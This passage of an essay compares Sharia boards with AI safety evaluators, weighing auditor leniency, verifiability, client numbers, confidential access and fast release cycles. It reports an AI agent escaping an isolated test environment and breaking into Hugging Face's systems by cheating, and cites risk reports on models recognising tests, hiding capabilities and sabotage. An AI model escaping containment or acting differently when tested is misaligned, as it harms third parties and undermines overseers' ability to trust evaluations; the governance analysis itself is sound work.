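Developers could also shop for an insurer. An insurer that ignored the serious flaw could charge less than its competitors. With a 1.5% chance of a payout each year, it would have an 86% chance of going ten years without one, so its managers might collect bonuses for a decade before anyone learned that its prices had been too low.

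## How far the religious record applies to AI

The record of Sharia boards could serve as a warning about AI evaluators, but only through an argument from comparison:

1. Client-pays review of religious compliance has often been lenient.
2. Certain causes explain the leniency.
3. The same causes are present in AI assessment.
4. Therefore, AI assessment will tend to be lenient.

The argument from Sharia boards to AI auditors depends on shared causes. Both fields are small and many of their members know each other, but that matters only if it helped make Sharia boards lenient.

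Modest doubts about each premise also compound. If someone is 80% sure of the first premise and 70% sure of each of the other two, and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is 39%. The conclusion could still be true if a premise failed, because AI assessment might be lenient for reasons unconnected with Islamic banks. The pollution audits in Gujarat give some reason to expect such leniency.

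Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Sharia boards with AI auditors, so the one made here is new and untested. In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), British officials at the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit looked to other fields for lessons about certifying AI. The fields they named ranged from aerospace and nuclear safety to bioethics, and none was religious. Twentytwo13's *Malaysia can write the world’s first rulebook for Syariah AI* comes closer, since it proposes building on Malaysia's Sharia governance to certify AI products. But it addresses whether AI complies with Sharia, not whether AI evaluators share the scholars' incentives.

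Whether religious review has been lenient depends partly on whose reading of the law is right. A jurist who agrees with the International Islamic Fiqh Academy will count every approval of organised tawarruq as lenient, while a Malaysian scholar may count none. The premise that review has been lenient is better supported where it concerns procedure. In Hasan's survey, for example, a fifth of institutions did not give their boards access to all records.

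### Why the fee cannot be the whole cause

American food companies pay their kosher certifiers, who have a good record, so payment by the client alone can't explain leniency. A better explanation is that the client can also replace the reviewer and control the evidence, and that the reviewer loses little from a wrong verdict. Khorshid (2019), in *Adding Social Responsibility and Accountability to the Mandate of Shari‘a Advisory Boards*, describes Sharia advisers as rarely accountable or closely supervised. Kosher agencies, by contrast, have to worry about shoppers and rival agencies.

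The evidence that these conditions caused the leniency is mostly indirect. Nobody seems to have tracked how scholars' views change after a bank appoints them, and the best causal evidence still comes from the Gujarat experiment, which studied pollution auditors rather than religious scholars.

AI assessors work under most of the same conditions. Drawing partly on the history of American company audits, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) similarly warn in *Outsider Oversight* that nondisclosure agreements, financial conflicts and competition for work may compromise auditors hired by technology companies. METR takes no fees from developers but still depends on them for access.

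However, a cause present in both fields can be much stronger in one, so the differences between the fields also matter.

### Can anyone show that a verdict was wrong?

A fatwa rests on the authority of religious texts and of the scholars who interpret them. If a board approves tawarruq and a stricter jurist objects, no measurement can settle the dispute, and believers have to decide whose learning they trust. Only the factual part of the review can be checked, for example by asking a warehouse whether the copper was there.

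Some AI safety claims are much easier to check. Suppose a developer says that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts to get round it. About 3,000 attempts without a failure would support the claim with 95% confidence, if they resembled what real attackers would try. Software can make that many attempts quickly, and a second evaluator could repeat the test. A lenient verdict on such a claim is riskier for the reviewer than a lenient fatwa, so the religious record probably makes this kind of testing look less trustworthy than it is.

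Claims about rare catastrophes are different. Suppose one evaluator puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, someone who initially found the two estimates equally credible would still give the higher one a 48% chance of being the right one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of a verdict that no single test could refute. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment of an unknown and pervasive kind is very unlikely. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

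An outside reviewer of such a report is mostly limited to looking for weak steps in the reasoning. METR did this when it questioned whether the July models were still below Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This is more like one jurist criticising another's argument than a technician repeating a smoke measurement.

Later evidence can test some of the steps. In May 2026 METR objected that an earlier Anthropic report had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's November estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, probably in large part because of AI, is consistent with that objection. METR made both judgements, so the second does not independently confirm the first, but few fatwas are tested even to that extent.

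For catastrophic risks, then, AI assessment shares the main weakness of a fatwa, and a mistake could do far more damage.

### Harm to people who never bought the product

A mistaken fatwa mainly affects believers who chose an Islamic bank, and they can move their money if they lose confidence in its scholars. Many jurists also hold that a layperson who follows a qualified scholar in good faith is not to blame for the scholar's error, which limits the religious harm to the customer.

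An AI failure can harm people who had no say in the matter. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The harm fell on another company whether or not the agent went "rogue", a word some experts thought was wrong. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what it was asked to do, by cheating.

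AI Frontiers uses this difference to explain why manufacturers can pay Underwriters Laboratories without compromising its tests. People who buy a toaster are usually the ones a faulty toaster would hurt, so they want strict testing and manufacturers have a reason to pay for it. An AI developer's customers have less reason to insist on protection for other people.

Suppose a flaw in a model will cause $10 million of harm on average, of which $1 million falls on the developer's customers. A stricter review would cost $3 million and prevent all the harm. The review is worth having, but the customers would not pay for it because it would save them only $1 million. Leniency is therefore more likely in AI than in Islamic banking or kosher food, where the people who rely on the verdict are also the ones it protects.

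Some of the outsiders are powerful, though. A company like Hugging Face can publish its own account of an incident, hire lawyers and campaign for stricter review. A person who lost their savings to an AI-assisted fraud would find it much harder even to learn which model was involved.

### Four developers instead of hundreds of banks

There are hundreds of Islamic banks, so a Sharia advisory firm could in principle have dozens of clients. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. METR's pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents used inside these companies, which began in February 2026, covered four of them. On a simple model of reputation, a reviewer with four clients would have to face ten times the chance of exposure that a reviewer with 40 clients would need to stay honest.

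*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to study how to reward AI auditors. In the model, each auditor decides whether to pay for good methods, and AI companies see that decision before choosing how safely to behave. The government wants good auditing but can't tell directly which auditors are good.

In the model, paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch fails to reward good auditing. Companies that face a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and never recovers the cost of its methods. Bova et al. recommend paying all auditors except those found to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for revoking IVOs' licences.

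The main version of the model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Reducing the auditors to about ten did not change the results, but reducing the companies to about ten weakened the benefit of the payments. Only six companies signed the White House accord. The model also assumes that companies can recognise a good auditor, and the recommended payments work only if the government is good at finding what auditors missed. The model is therefore a reason to worry about small numbers of clients, but it does not measure how much they matter.

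When an auditor has few clients, each review also gets more attention. Journalists and rival researchers read METR's reports closely, while a small bank's annual Sharia report may have hardly any readers outside the bank. If the extra attention made exposure ten times as likely, it would offset the difference between 40 clients and four. Nobody knows whether the effect is that large, and attention helps only where readers can see enough to find a mistake.

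### Evidence that readers cannot check

Sharia scholars see confidential material too, and the Islamic Financial Services Board (2009) covered confidentiality in a separate part of its guiding principles on Sharia governance. But outsiders can often judge the main legal question without seeing that material. Critics of Goldman Sachs's sukuk worked from a public prospectus, and any jurist can assess organised tawarruq from a description of its steps.

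Reviewers of AI developers depend much more on what the company shows them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and further non-public evidence that Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version, saw a draft of an internal Anthropic review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

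A developer could mislead a reviewer by choosing which documents to share and how to word its answers. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but a reader of the finished review would have trouble telling if it had, and so might the reviewer. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic properly. If so, METR would leave much of the evidence unexamined even with full access.

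Secrecy does the most damage when the evidence is ambiguous. In its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A reviewer's leanings have the most influence in such cases, and readers cannot correct for them without seeing the evidence.

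The need for secret access therefore makes capture more likely in AI and harder to detect. Keeping evaluators out would not solve the problem, because better access also gives them more to criticise. It would help if a body other than the developer guaranteed access, as the arbitration authority that Kalkar and colleagues propose would do.

### Verdicts that go out of date

ADIB's *Inside the Shari'a governance system of an Islamic bank* describes Sharia compliance as a process that continues throughout a product's life, but a murabaha contract that a board approved five years ago may have changed little since. Financial technology is making the boards' work less settled, and Meero (2025) argues in *Governance of FinTech Innovations in Islamic banking* that Sharia boards in the Gulf need more digital expertise to review new products.

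AI models change much faster. METR published its verdict on the automated-research risks of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, 113 days later. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and that Anthropic released the more capable Mythos two months later. At that pace, a verdict that takes 113 days will often be about a model the developer has already surpassed.

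If a developer releases a model every ten weeks and each review takes four weeks, the public has a verdict on the latest model 60% of the time. If the developer starts releasing a model every five weeks and reviews still take four, that falls to 20%.

An old finding of low risk is more likely to be too reassuring than too harsh because models generally become more capable, although the developer may have improved its safeguards since the review. A reviewer in a hurry will also rely more on the developer's own account. But frequent releases give other reviewers more chances to find what the last one missed.

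Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose timing each review according to what it covers. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance, in depth at regular intervals, and again after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the live system's behavior.

### Which AI reviews suit private firms

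The differences affect some kinds of AI assessment more than others. An auditor who checks whether staff followed a written procedure needs to know few dangerous secrets, and the procedure may stay the same for a year. Testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities requires far more access, and the evaluator may have to start again with the next model.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* to work out which AI reviews governments should carry out themselves. The regimes cover aircraft safety, radio equipment, medical software, company accounts, financial securities and large online platforms, plus cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. All are American except the one for online platforms, which is European.

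They rated each regime on seven factors, including how uncertain the risks are, how much harm could fall on outsiders, how costly it is to verify a claim, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these four were high and a few firms dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public officials judge the evidence themselves, whereas private parties do most of the auditing of company accounts and radio equipment.

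From these cases, Stein and colleagues derived three steps for choosing an auditor:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical enough to need a public body or an auditor appointed by one. They consider an auditor chosen by the firm acceptable only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. A large number of audits that need little sensitive information favours private auditors.
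3. Choose the type of auditor that best meets both needs.

Applied to AI, the steps divide the work roughly as follows:

| Type of assessment | Why it needs more or less independence | Suggested reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as risk procedures and who is responsible for them | Other industries have mature methods, and disclosure would seldom harm the public | Private auditors under public oversight |
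| Security against theft and intrusion | Methods are fairly mature, but some of the information is sensitive | Mostly private auditors under public oversight |
| Standard benchmarks using black-box access | Tests are largely automatic and need little secret information | Private evaluators under public oversight |
| Grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks | Tests are specialised and could reveal ways to misuse the model | Public bodies, or specialists they appoint |

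Sharia review would probably be near the private end on the same factors. Little of the harm falls on outsiders, there are hundreds of banks to review, and most of the contracts are familiar. A country could therefore reasonably tolerate Islamic banks paying their own reviewers and still refuse to let a developer choose who tests whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon.

The study is only moderate evidence for this division of labour. Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the nine regimes worked. They assumed that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry, so their results describe what governments have done more than what has succeeded. A government might have taken over one kind of audit after a famous accident and left another to private firms because those firms lobbied well. Some of the ratings are also rough. For instance,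 Stein and colleagues judged public concern by counting Google News results and the rarity of an auditor's skills by salaries.

Governments may also lack the knowledge to do the critical tests. For this reason, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes licensed private regulators that remain under the government's democratic control. AI Frontiers replies that a government expert enough to supervise such regulators would need them much less.

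That reply is stronger for some reviews than for others. In the regimes Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies that oversaw private auditors could rely more on generalists, because these bodies were checking the auditors and their procedures. Bodies that tested complex products themselves needed specialists, who make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. A government might therefore be able to supervise governance audits long before it can test a frontier model well.

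Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body doing the critical AI tests in the United States or the European Union would need hundreds of auditing staff. They based the estimate on an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so the number needed by late 2026 is probably higher.
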